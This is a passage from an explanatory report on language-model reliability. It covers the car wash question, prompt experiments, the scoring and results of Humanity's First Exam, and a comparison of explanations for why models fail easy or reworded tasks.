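Neither experiment included a trip for which walking was the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored 100% too. The CORE-100 study checked for this by testing four prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and a third to break the goal into parts. These three prompts and four models made 12 prespecified combinations. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into parts raised its selectivity by 0.04, which was the only significant improvement among the 12 after correction for multiple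 tests. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 far more often acted as if a constraint applied when it was absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where the constraint was present hardly changed, so testing only those questions would have made the prompt look harmless.

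On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of all questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in HOB but lost selectivity on CORE-100. The researchers can't say which of the many differences between the two tests is responsible.

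These results show that a gain on the car wash question alone is weak evidence that a prompt works. They don't refute Jo's results, because the tests didn't include the four-step prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on most of the constraint-present questions. Wu and colleagues found three prompts helpful on SaliTrap, but that is also weak evidence that the prompts work. Every request in that benchmark is impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would get a perfect score.

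### Whether the question is unclear

Many people who saw the wrong answers online blamed the question. It never says where the car is, and a self-service customer might have left it at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes company scientist Marina Danilevsky, who sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can tell what a user wants. She adds that a model that kept asking people what they meant would drive them crazy.

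The human results give this objection some support, since 28.5% of 10,000 people chose walking. They may have answered in haste or imagined a different situation. The car wash question may also have failed the checks for CORE-100. A scenario with the same number as HOB's main car wash question is listed among those the raters still disagreed on after one rewrite, although the disagreement may have been about the constraint-absent version.

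In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks used an even vaguer wording, telling nine AI systems only that the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, without stating that the person wanted to wash the car now. Roughly half of the systems failed.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the wrong answers, however. Wunderlich found that models typically recommended walking because it saves fuel. That argument assumes the person would otherwise drive the car to the car wash, so the car can't already be there. In Jo's experiment, the facts about the user included that the car was parked in the driveway, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. The pairs in CORE-100 had passed a check for human agreement, yet models still missed presence constraints more than any other kind.

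Another IBM scientist, Chris Hay, says the failing models are usually small or have reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the ordinary version was never right, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

Another complaint is that the question is too simple to reveal anything about systems that do far harder work. According to its rules, *The Carwash Test* is meant to check whether a system keeps track of what the question is about when a detail such as a short distance suggests the wrong answer, not to measure overall ability. One question can test this for only one detail, so a set like CORE-100 is needed to show whether the weakness is general.

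### After the question became famous

Danilevsky also told IBM that the car wash question no longer works as a test because models have learned it, but this was not true of all models. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. GLM-5 was among the models that chose walking, although it had chosen driving in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs.

Correct answers have still become harder to interpret. In another Opper session, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving, described this as the intuition behind the "AI car wash test", and cited web pages about the test. A model that searches the web can find the answer there even if its training data didn't include it, so questions about tyre shops and other less famous errands are better tests. GPT-5.4 still missed about half of the presence questions in July.

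Tests under the rules of *The Carwash Test* continued until 3 May 2026 and covered systems as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3. No car wash scores appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues tested such models in November, but on newly written everyday questions.

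## A test of everyday questions that must be answered right every time

The car wash question and similar questions test one kind of oversight, but Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions on 20 kinds of elementary task. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often leading models fail such tasks when they have to succeed every time, and whether they fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently.

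### How the questions were chosen

The researchers began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes in logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and answering questions with a false premise. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. They then labelled the skills each question needed and identified 23 separate abilities.

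They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each ability. In the finished test, each seed has three variants, and the four questions together form a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The 136 families are spread unevenly over the 23 abilities. Thirteen families test whether a model obeys strict instructions, such as a ban on something it would normally write. Eight involve manipulating symbols by a rule, four involve everyday physics, three involve simple arithmetic and two involve cause and effect. Three abilities, including analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", have no families.

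A seed had to meet three requirements. Reviewers had to give it the tags Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value, the tags for the criteria described in the first section. It had to test a single ability, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness. And at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers ran this check in May and June 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

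The requirement that each question test a single ability is hard to meet. One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Kelly and colleagues class this as colour identification, but a model also has to read the words and find the third letter of each. The other published example asks for the number of mugs without steam, so a model has to decide which mugs are in front and which are steaming, then count. A wrong answer to either question doesn't show which step failed.

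### Sixteen correct answers in a row

On the main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Earlier tests usually repeated a question or varied it, but not both. Wunderlich repeated the same car wash question, while the Apple researchers changed the names and numbers in arithmetic problems.

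An invented family with made-up results shows how the scoring works. The example uses six runs because each model in the study answered every question six times.

| Question | Answer | Correct runs out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the third letter of each word in "green apples fall slowly". | e, p, l, o | 6 |
| Take the words "green apples fall slowly" and write down letter number three of each. | e, p, l, o | 6 |
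| Give the third letter of each word in "bright lamps hang outside". | i, m, n, t | 5 |
| Give the third letter of each word in this column: river, stone, cloud, paper. | v, o, o, p | 6 |

There are 15 ways to pick four runs out of six. For the third question, only five of these picks contain no mistake, so its estimated chance of four correct answers in a row is one third. For the other questions it is 1. If cⱼ is the number of correct runs on question j, the estimate for the whole family is the product over its four questions:

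family pass^4 = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of n. The invented family scores 1/3, although 23 of the 24 answers were right. A benchmark score is the average over all 136 families. The published scores fit this kind of estimate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of families. The best model's 92.4%, for example, would equal 125.7 of the 136 families.

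Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart and gives credit for a family that the model solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference the Family Reliability Gap:

gap = family pass@4 − family pass^4

"At least once" could mean that one correct answer among the 16 is enough, or that each of the four questions needs at least one. On the first reading, a model could score 100% on family pass@4 and still never solve some of the variants.

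### The scores of 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models, including smaller, faster and cheaper ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, and the smallest gap, 7.6 points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The largest gap was 80.1 points.

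The lenient measure hardly separates the models. Among 12 of them, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who looked only at pass@4 would see almost no difference between the best model and one that makes at least one mistake in most families.

Small differences in family pass^4 can still come from the choice of questions. The four questions in a family resemble one another, so the test contains closer to 136 independent pieces of evidence than 544. The researchers allow for this by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the scores vary, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. By a rough calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's score has a margin of error of four or five points either way. Its lead over Gemini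 4 Carbon is too large to come from the choice of questions, but models ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt, so it misses about one in 45. Rojas also writes that the best model gets about one easy question in 13 wrong, but that figure counts question families, each of which gives the model 16 chances to fail.

### Random slips or particular weak spots

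Kelly and colleagues use the gap between the lenient and strict scores to tell whether models lack an ability or fail to use it consistently. A model that scores 100% on the lenient measure and 92.4% on the strict one can evidently answer correctly in every family of questions, but doesn't do so every time. On the Alice puzzle, by contrast, some 2024 models almost never found the answer.

Astra's mistakes cluster in a few families, whereas those of Model A in the first section would be spread evenly. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time.

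The published figures allow an estimate of how few families contained mistakes. Six runs of 544 questions make 3,264 answers, and 2.2% of those is about 72 mistakes. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families on the strict measure. If the score is calculated as above, even a single mistake removes two thirds of a family's credit, so the mistakes must fall within 11 to 15 families. Astra got an average of five to seven out of 24 answers wrong in each of those families. It made no mistakes in at least 121 families.

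A model can make five or six mistakes in a family in two ways. It might miss one variant on every run and always solve the other three. It would then be consistent on each question, and only a change of wording, objects or layout would make it fail. Or it might be inconsistent between runs, missing each of the four questions once or twice. Family pass^4 penalises both, and the gap doesn't separate them, but comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on each question would. The difference matters to users because taking the majority of several answers helps only with inconsistency between runs.

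Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, as it would if its errors were independent and the tasks long enough. If the errors cluster in certain kinds of steps, average accuracy is a much poorer guide to whether the model will fail a given task. It would hardly ever fail a task made up of steps it always gets right, but it might often fail even a short task that includes a step it tends to get wrong.

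Humanity's First Exam asks for one reply at a time from models that have no web search and can't run code, so it doesn't test AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Kelly and colleagues chose this setup so that the results would reflect the model instead of the software around it. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* does test agents, and it also reports a substantial gap in every model between pass@k, how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, how often all k succeed. Across models released over 24 months, the agents' accuracy rose steadily but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders.

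### Pictures and extra reasoning

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

Visual mistakes make up 73% of the total partly because so many questions include pictures. Of the 136 families, 79 combine text with images and 57 use text alone, so 58% of the questions include a picture. Even if every non-visual mistake had occurred on a text question, picture questions would have produced about twice as many mistakes per question as text questions. The true ratio is higher if some non-visual mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic about objects in a photograph, occurred on picture questions. Text questions are therefore easier for these models, but more than a quarter of the mistakes weren't visual. If the 73% pools mistakes from all 18 models, it mostly reflects the weaker ones,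 which made most of the mistakes.

Giving models more computing time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This would be expected if models misread the picture before they begin to reason, though the result doesn't prove that they do. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), which relays an account by the news site The Decoder, states that more computing time doesn't solve the problem. That is true of the test as a whole, because nearly three quarters of the wrong answers would remain even if longer reasoning removed every mistake outside visual perception. But a higher reasoning setting may be worth paying for if someone uses a model only for text.

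Rojas notes that the leaderboard lists each model at a particular reasoning setting, and that scores change with the amount of computing used for each answer. Two models can therefore swap places in the ranking because a company adjusts a setting, even if the models themselves haven't changed.

### How people did

Faisal reports that for each seed in the final test, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The five best models scored 96% to 98%, although their figures also include the variants. The test therefore doesn't show that people are more accurate than the leading models on single attempts.

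If the 90.8% covers only the seeds that the researchers kept, all four raters were right on about 86 of them, and each of the other 50, more than a third of the total, had one wrong answer. "Elementary" here means that most people get the answer. Some of the wrong answers may come from haste or from a picture that is hard to make out.

The raters' figure is for one attempt at each question, so people weren't held to the same standard as the models. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, close to the score of the weakest model. Real people would probably do much better, because their mistakes are unlikely to be independent either. Someone who can count the mugs once can usually count them again. But people also get bored, and they remember their previous answers, which the models can't do between separate runs.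 A fair comparison would need people to answer whole families on several occasions, several days apart. Without that, the 85.8% average of the top five can't be compared with a human figure, which shouldn't be assumed to be 100%.

The rater check also limits what the test can show about difficulty, because it removed every seed that more than one rater in four got wrong. The remaining seeds are all fairly easy for people, so a large difference in human difficulty can hardly explain why models miss some questions and solve others. This fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that the questions that are hard for models often aren't the ones people rate as hard.

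### Questions kept because a model had failed them

The researchers discarded any candidate question for Humanity's First Exam that all five models on the panel answered correctly in all four attempts, however typical it was of what people ask. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail ordinary easy questions.

Suppose someone writes 1,000 easy questions, and the test keeps only the 100 that the panel doesn't answer perfectly. Another model that fails eight of those 100 and none of the other 900 has failed 8% of the test but only 0.8% of the easy questions. A model might also fail some of the 900, but the test would not detect this. Turning a score into an everyday error rate would require knowing how many candidate questions the panel answered perfectly and how well the candidates represent what people ask. The second is harder to establish, because the project started from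 mistakes that had spread on social media, and its reviewers favoured questions on which a failure looks absurd.

The filter is fairly loose, because five models answered each question four times and one wrong answer out of the 20 was enough to keep a seed. Even if every model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would have an 18% chance of being kept. Some seeds were probably kept because of a single unlucky run, and others because only the small Flash-Lite model often got them wrong. This helps explain how the best models got about 97% of answers right on questions chosen because models had failed them.

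Choosing questions that models have missed makes sense for a test that has to tell strong models apart, because questions that every model always solves can't do that. It is also less of a problem here than in SaliTrap, the set of impossible requests, where the researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed. The top models in Humanity's First Exam, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, weren't on the panel used to select the questions, so their mistakes are good evidence that some weaknesses of earlier models have persisted.

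However, the choice of panel could have affected the ranking. Two of its five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the test contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models than a balanced panel would have produced. Rojas stresses that a rival's model came out ahead on Google's own test. That is evidence that Google didn't favour itself, but it doesn't show that the questions were neutral between companies. Comparing scores on the seeds that only one company's models had failed would show whether the panel mattered.

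The finished test also leaves out image generation, because the researchers wanted answers that could be marked objectively. They kept 432 of the questions private, so outsiders can check only the other 112 for ambiguous pictures or disputable answers.

Google is also running a competition on Kaggle, its site for data science contests, until 15 December. It offers prizes worth $50,000 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and the organisers expect the winning entries to shape later versions of the test. Replacing questions that have become too easy keeps the test useful for ranking new models. But the new questions are again chosen because models fail them, and those models are stronger than the ones used before, so a better model could get a lower score on a later version. Progress can be measured only on questions that stay the same between versions.

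## Why models fail easy and reworded tasks: the explanations compared

In all seven bodies of evidence, from the paired questions of 2024 to Humanity's First Exam, a model succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks no harder. The failures have little else in common. Some recur on every run, others occur in one run out of ten, and a few turn out to be mistakes in the answer key. The cause is hard to trace in commercial models because companies don't publish their training data. Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is useful here because all of its training data is known.

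### A small model with known training data

Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 tokens, one for each tile and one for the empty square. Each move was one more token, the number of the tile that slides, and a full stop marked a solved puzzle. A teacher program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token of the teacher's solutions. Before training, the model made random moves, most of them impossible. Afterwards it matched the teacher move for move on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, solved two others by a different route and failed on two. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have got this score by memorising them.

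Bhatia then gave the model a board that was already solved. The correct response was a full stop immediately after the 16 board tokens, but the model made a few moves and then tried to slide a blocked tile. The full stop had almost certainly never come so early in training, because the chance that a million random boards include the solved one is about one in ten million.

The model's skill on hard boards and its failures on easy ones therefore have the same cause. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, so training often corrected the model's mistakes on well-scrambled boards but rarely on easy ones, which seldom appeared. The model's accuracy is nearly perfect at the difficulty levels typical of random boards and drops steeply on easier ones, whereas people who learn the puzzle master the easy boards first.

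Most other explanations don't apply to this failure. The board notation is unambiguous, and nobody disputes what a solved board looks like. The first wrong moves weren't random slips either, because Bhatia always took the most probable move, and the model assigned those moves a probability of over 97%. But a commercial model's training text contains many easy problems, so although the experiment proves that a narrow range of examples can produce such a gap, it doesn't prove that this caused any particular gap in ChatGPT or Claude.

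### Common tasks and likely answers

Large models might show a weaker version of the same effect, since they have seen almost every kind of task but some far more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. This should hold even when a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

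One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words but only 13% of unlikely ones, even though the rule is the same for every message. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

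The wrong answer is fluent English that starts with the right letter, which suggests that the model combines evidence from the coded letters with how likely the words are in English. Suppose the correct word is three times as likely as a wrong one judging by the coded letters alone, but the wrong word is ten times as likely at that point in an English sentence. A system that multiplies the two kinds of evidence will rate the wrong word more than three times as likely as the correct one. If the system were better at the cipher, the coded letters would be stronger evidence for the correct word, and the probability of the sentence would matter less.

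Results from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, fit this account. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on this model. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, but a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. It also wrote far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although it was almost always right on both. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2026, so the present size of the effect is unknown.

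Of the seven bodies of evidence, the famous puzzles made trivial fit this explanation best, because models often gave the solution to the original puzzle. Newer models still do this, but it accounts for a small share of their mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model had solved the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. The nonsense strings that Zhang and colleagues put before questions fit less well. The changes in different models' results were unrelated, whereas models that learn from much the same internet text might be expected to have trouble with the same questions.

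### Memorised questions

Contamination concerns particular questions rather than kinds of text. A model that has stored the answer to a published question can get that question right and a variant wrong. This explains why the success doesn't carry over, but not why the model can't work out the variant.

Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern when they trained a small Llama model on the Alice puzzle and it still failed the extended version. Contamination doesn't fit the results from Yang and colleagues' paired questions, because the easy questions were public and the hard ones were new. Stored answers should have helped with the easy questions, which the models missed. Contamination also can't explain the failures on Humanity's First Exam, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for it.

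Memorising questions and relying on common text both improve a model's results on familiar material. A newly written question of a common type, with a likely answer, can distinguish between these two explanations, because familiarity with that type of text helps a model answer it but memorised answers don't. Release dates can also help, because a model finished before a question was published can't have memorised it.

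### A strong cue and an unstated fact

In the car wash question, the short distance suggests walking, while the need to bring the car is left for the reader to infer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express the competition between the two as a ratio. Leaving out small terms, their result is

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (f₁ / f₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

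Here f₁ is how often the misleading association, such as the one between short distances and walking, occurs in training text, and f₂ is how often the relevant one occurs. c₁ and c₂ are how strongly each association leads to its answer once the model relies on it. If the misleading association is much more common, the model gives the wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models fail because they lack the relevant knowledge. They described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Many mistakes remained even when the model had correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact. Wu and colleagues found much the same with impossible requests. Telling the models what the catch was worked about as well as asking about the fact separately.

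The formula depends on a strong assumption, which is that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations. The distance tests that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Model Says Walk* contradict this. At a distance d, a model's score s, which is positive when it prefers walking, roughly follows

s(car wash, d) = s(coffee shop, d) − b

For each model, the amount b was about the same at every distance, and it ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. So the car only subtracted a fixed amount from a preference already set by distance. For Qwen3.5-27B at 10 metres, subtracting 3.7 from a starting score of 6.1 still left a preference for walking. Hu and colleagues accept that their assumption fails when a model has often seen the two associations together, which may now be true because the car wash question is famous.

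If this explanation is right, stating the missing fact should help, and Li and colleagues tested that too. In one scenario, they added either that a couch was far too heavy to carry or, for comparison, an equally long remark about its light grey cover. The irrelevant remark had almost no effect. Compared with the remark, the useful fact raised the share of choices that respected the constraint by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models gained at most 7 points, partly because they had missed fewer constraints to begin with.

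All ten models in that study also sometimes made the opposite mistake, acting on a constraint that no longer applied. A cue that outweighs a hidden fact can't explain this. It looks more like a general preference for the cautious option, and the study doesn't establish where such a preference comes from.

### Random slips

If sampling causes a mistake, the mistake should appear in some runs and not others, and the majority answer over several runs should usually be right. This fits part of the results on Humanity's First Exam. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict family measure came from questions a model got right in some runs and wrong in others, and the other half came from questions it missed in all six runs.

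The balance is very different for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. On individual questions, it scored 97.9% on pass@4 and 97.5% on pass^4, so it can have been inconsistent on only a few. It appears to have got about eleven of the 544 questions wrong every time. Those eleven would account for roughly nine tenths of its mistakes, and a majority vote would fix none of them. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 85.4% and 60.9% on the same measures, so it has much more to gain from voting.

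A model can make a repeatable mistake on a question and still have the ability that the question tests. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 93.8% on pass^4 for single questions. If its failures were unrelated, it would pass all four questions in a family 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%, so missing one question was only a weak sign that it would miss the other three. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had just one missed question. These models seem to have trouble with particular wordings, objects or layouts rather than with whole abilities.

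Variation between runs doesn't prove that a mistake is random either. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 2.4 on the car wash question gives "drive" a probability of about 8%, if "walk" and "drive" are the only possible answers. In ten sampled runs, it would have a 58% chance of answering "drive" at least once. A tester might conclude that the model can solve the problem but sometimes makes mistakes. But it consistently favors the wrong answer, so majority voting across runs would make its result worse.

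### Pictures, letters and counting

Many models of late 2026 accept pictures, and misreading them is now the largest known source of these models' elementary mistakes. In 40% of the cases Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element. In 16%, the mistake involved an object, such as one key in a bunch, that was partly out of sight, overlapped another or had something drawn over it.

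People find these questions comparatively easy. On the full set of candidate questions, human raters were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the final set, models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on mathematics and rule-following (98%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). A tester could find out whether a model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it by replacing the picture with an accurate description. If the model then succeeds, its mistake was in reading the picture.

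Text can cause similar trouble because a model receives tokens instead of letters. The scrambled competition problems showed this most clearly. But models miscount even when the items are separate and identical. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models sequences of one repeated symbol and asked how many symbols each sequence contained. Accuracy was high up to some length and then collapsed. Across models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

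One leading model's counting limit for the letter "a" fell from 89 to 19 when section signs replaced commas between the items. Still, across 16 models and 11 kinds of sequence, differences between models explained 77% of the variance in the limit (on a logarithmic scale), and the kind of sequence explained only 6%. How symbols are encoded is therefore only a small part of the problem.

Many of the wrong counts were round numbers. McCoy and colleagues had seen GPT-4 answer 30 when there were 29 letters, and they pointed out that 30 is much more common in text. Trouble with counting can thus combine with a tendency to give likely answers, so that a model gives a common number when its count fails. Dai and Fan also found a rough signal of the correct number in the early stages of processing in six open models, even for sequences that the models miscounted, so some of the information was present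 but didn't reach the answer.

### Faulty questions

Some failures are caused by flaws in the test. The clearest cases are the remarks added to school arithmetic, GPT-4o's false restatements of theorems, and the marking programs that rejected correct answers. In Kelly and colleagues' own checks, human raters confirmed that 251 families of questions had solvable seed questions, but an audit then removed 115 of those families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

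Faulty questions don't explain many of the remaining failures. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers on the final test and judged only 3% of them possibly correct, though a model may share the misreading it is supposed to detect. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced only 11 failures. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, but so would a picture that is hard for every model, and this family had passed the manual audit. The way to decide is to have careful people answer the question without seeing the answer key.

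### Which explanation fits which case

The table shows how well each explanation fits the seven bodies of evidence. "Strong" means an experiment directly supports the explanation for a substantial share of the failures, and "some" means the support is partial or indirect. "No" means the evidence is against the explanation or the explanation can't apply. A question mark means nobody has tested it properly.

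| Evidence | Memorised questions | Common text | Strong cue | Random slips | Pictures or letters | Faulty questions or marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired hard and easy questions | no | ? | some | some | no | some |
| Alice's brothers and sisters | some | ? | some | no | no | no |
| School arithmetic | ? | some | some | some | ? | some |
| Reworded benchmarks | ? | ? | ? | some | some | strong |
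| Competition problems and theorems | ? | ? | ? | some | strong | some |
| Car wash question | some | some | strong | some | no | some |
| Humanity's First Exam | no | some | ? | strong | strong | some |

For the Alice puzzle and the car wash, "some" under memorised questions refers to later successes, not to the failures. The Alice puzzle failures may be the hardest to explain. GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when Alice had one sister but almost never when she had four, and no explanation for this has strong support. The models could count the girls in the family, and the mistakes were too regular to be slips.

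Each explanation suggests a change that should remove the mistakes, or in the case of memorised questions, bring them out.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Use new questions of the same type and difficulty | Scores fall, but not for models older than the published questions |
| Common text | On new questions, compare likely and unlikely answers under the same rule | More mistakes on the unlikely answers |
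| Strong cue | State the hidden fact or weaken the cue | Fewer mistakes |
| Random slips | Take the majority answer over many runs | Few mistakes remain |
| Pictures or letters | Describe the picture in words, or separate the letters | Few mistakes remain |
| Faulty questions | Ask careful people who haven't seen the answer key | People give the model's answer or disagree with one another |

To compare any two explanations, a tester can make the change listed for each and see which has the expected result. A majority vote removes random slips but not errors caused by a learned cue. Having people confirm the answer key rules out a faulty question but not a misread picture. The hardest two to separate are a strong cue and reliance on common text, since a cue's strength may come from being common. Stating the hidden fact helps separate them, because it should correct a model that overlooked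 the need for a car but does nothing for a model that has trouble writing an unusual sentence.

### What longer reasoning repairs

Longer reasoning helps most when the model can write down the information it needs and use it later. Setting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning to high instead of low raised its strict family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The model can write down a carried digit or a letter's position as it works, but if it has misread a picture, its later steps start from the wrong information.

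A little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the whole test without reasoning and 44.7% at its high reasoning setting, and the low setting provided 78% of that improvement. Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest setting than at its lowest.

Counting identical items is an exception among text tasks. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that a running total is hard to use when every item looks the same, because the model can't find the place in the sequence that the total refers to. Some individual models did gain or lose a lot with reasoning on.

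The content of the written steps matters as well as their length. Jo's four-step prompt helped with the car wash question when it led the model to write down that the car had to move.

### What training and outside checks repair

Evidence that more varied training data helps is weaker. Bhatia's account implies that adding easy starting boards to the training set should close the gap in the 15 puzzle. In large models, though, extra training has often improved results on the version of a task that the model practised and on little else. This happened with the Llama model trained on the Alice puzzle and with Phi-3.5-mini, which got worse at arithmetic questions with two extra clauses after practising on questions with one. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* similarly reports that biases models share with people often return in a new context after developers have reduced them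 in another.

Training on more examples may also fail to teach a model a method. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research on multiplying large numbers, where a model has to store partial products and carried digits until it needs them. Standard training fails to teach this. Models did improve in the two small training experiments on easy and hard problems described earlier, so the choice of examples matters. But nobody has shown that training on a broad mixture removes brittleness in general.

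Outside checking has the best record, though only in cases where a program could carry out or verify the step that was going wrong. Phi-2 recovered its losses on arithmetic variants when a computer did the calculations, and the proof-checking system solved every AIME problem in both wordings. Neither program can check whether the model understood the question, so the proof-checking system also needs a step that compares each Lean statement with the original problem.

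No such program exists for the mug question or the car wash question. A second language model can check the answer, but it may make the same mistake, as GPT-5.4 did when it graded answers about constraints that no longer applied.

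## What a failure on an easy task says about what a model can do

When a model proves a theorem and then miscounts coffee mugs, it is tempting to conclude that it was never doing mathematics at all. Written out, the argument is:

1. Anyone who can do a hard task can do the easier tasks it rests on.
2. The model fails one of those easier tasks.
3. Therefore the model can't really do the hard task.

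Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is a better example than the mug count, which no proof depends on. The model failed on a board one move from completion, a stage that every solution passes through. Yet it solved nearly all scrambled boards, and anyone can check those solutions by sliding the tiles. This model's failure on the easier task therefore doesn't show that it can't do the harder one.

Lean checks every line of the Riemann proof, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the proof would still be correct even if the model that helped write it failed every question in Humanity's First Exam.

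The rule is fair for people, because they usually learn skills in order and keep using the simple ones. If a pupil hands in a perfect solution to a hard problem but can't do its simplest step, the teacher suspects copying. It is also reasonable to suspect copying when a model solves a published benchmark question, but a model couldn't have copied a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, because nobody had one.

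Failing an easier task once also may not show that a model can't do it. GPT-4 got the easy question about the painters wrong, although it had worked out the same 189 hours while solving the hard one. If "can" means "succeeds at least sometimes", one wrong answer doesn't show that GPT-4 can't do the easy question. The wrong answer does show this if "can" means "succeeds every time", but by that standard one right answer to the hard question doesn't show that GPT-4 can do the hard one.

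### Solving a problem, solving most such problems, and understanding the subject

The word "really" in the conclusion doesn't distinguish between three claims that each need different evidence: that the model has solved this problem, that it would solve most problems of this kind, and that it understands the subject.

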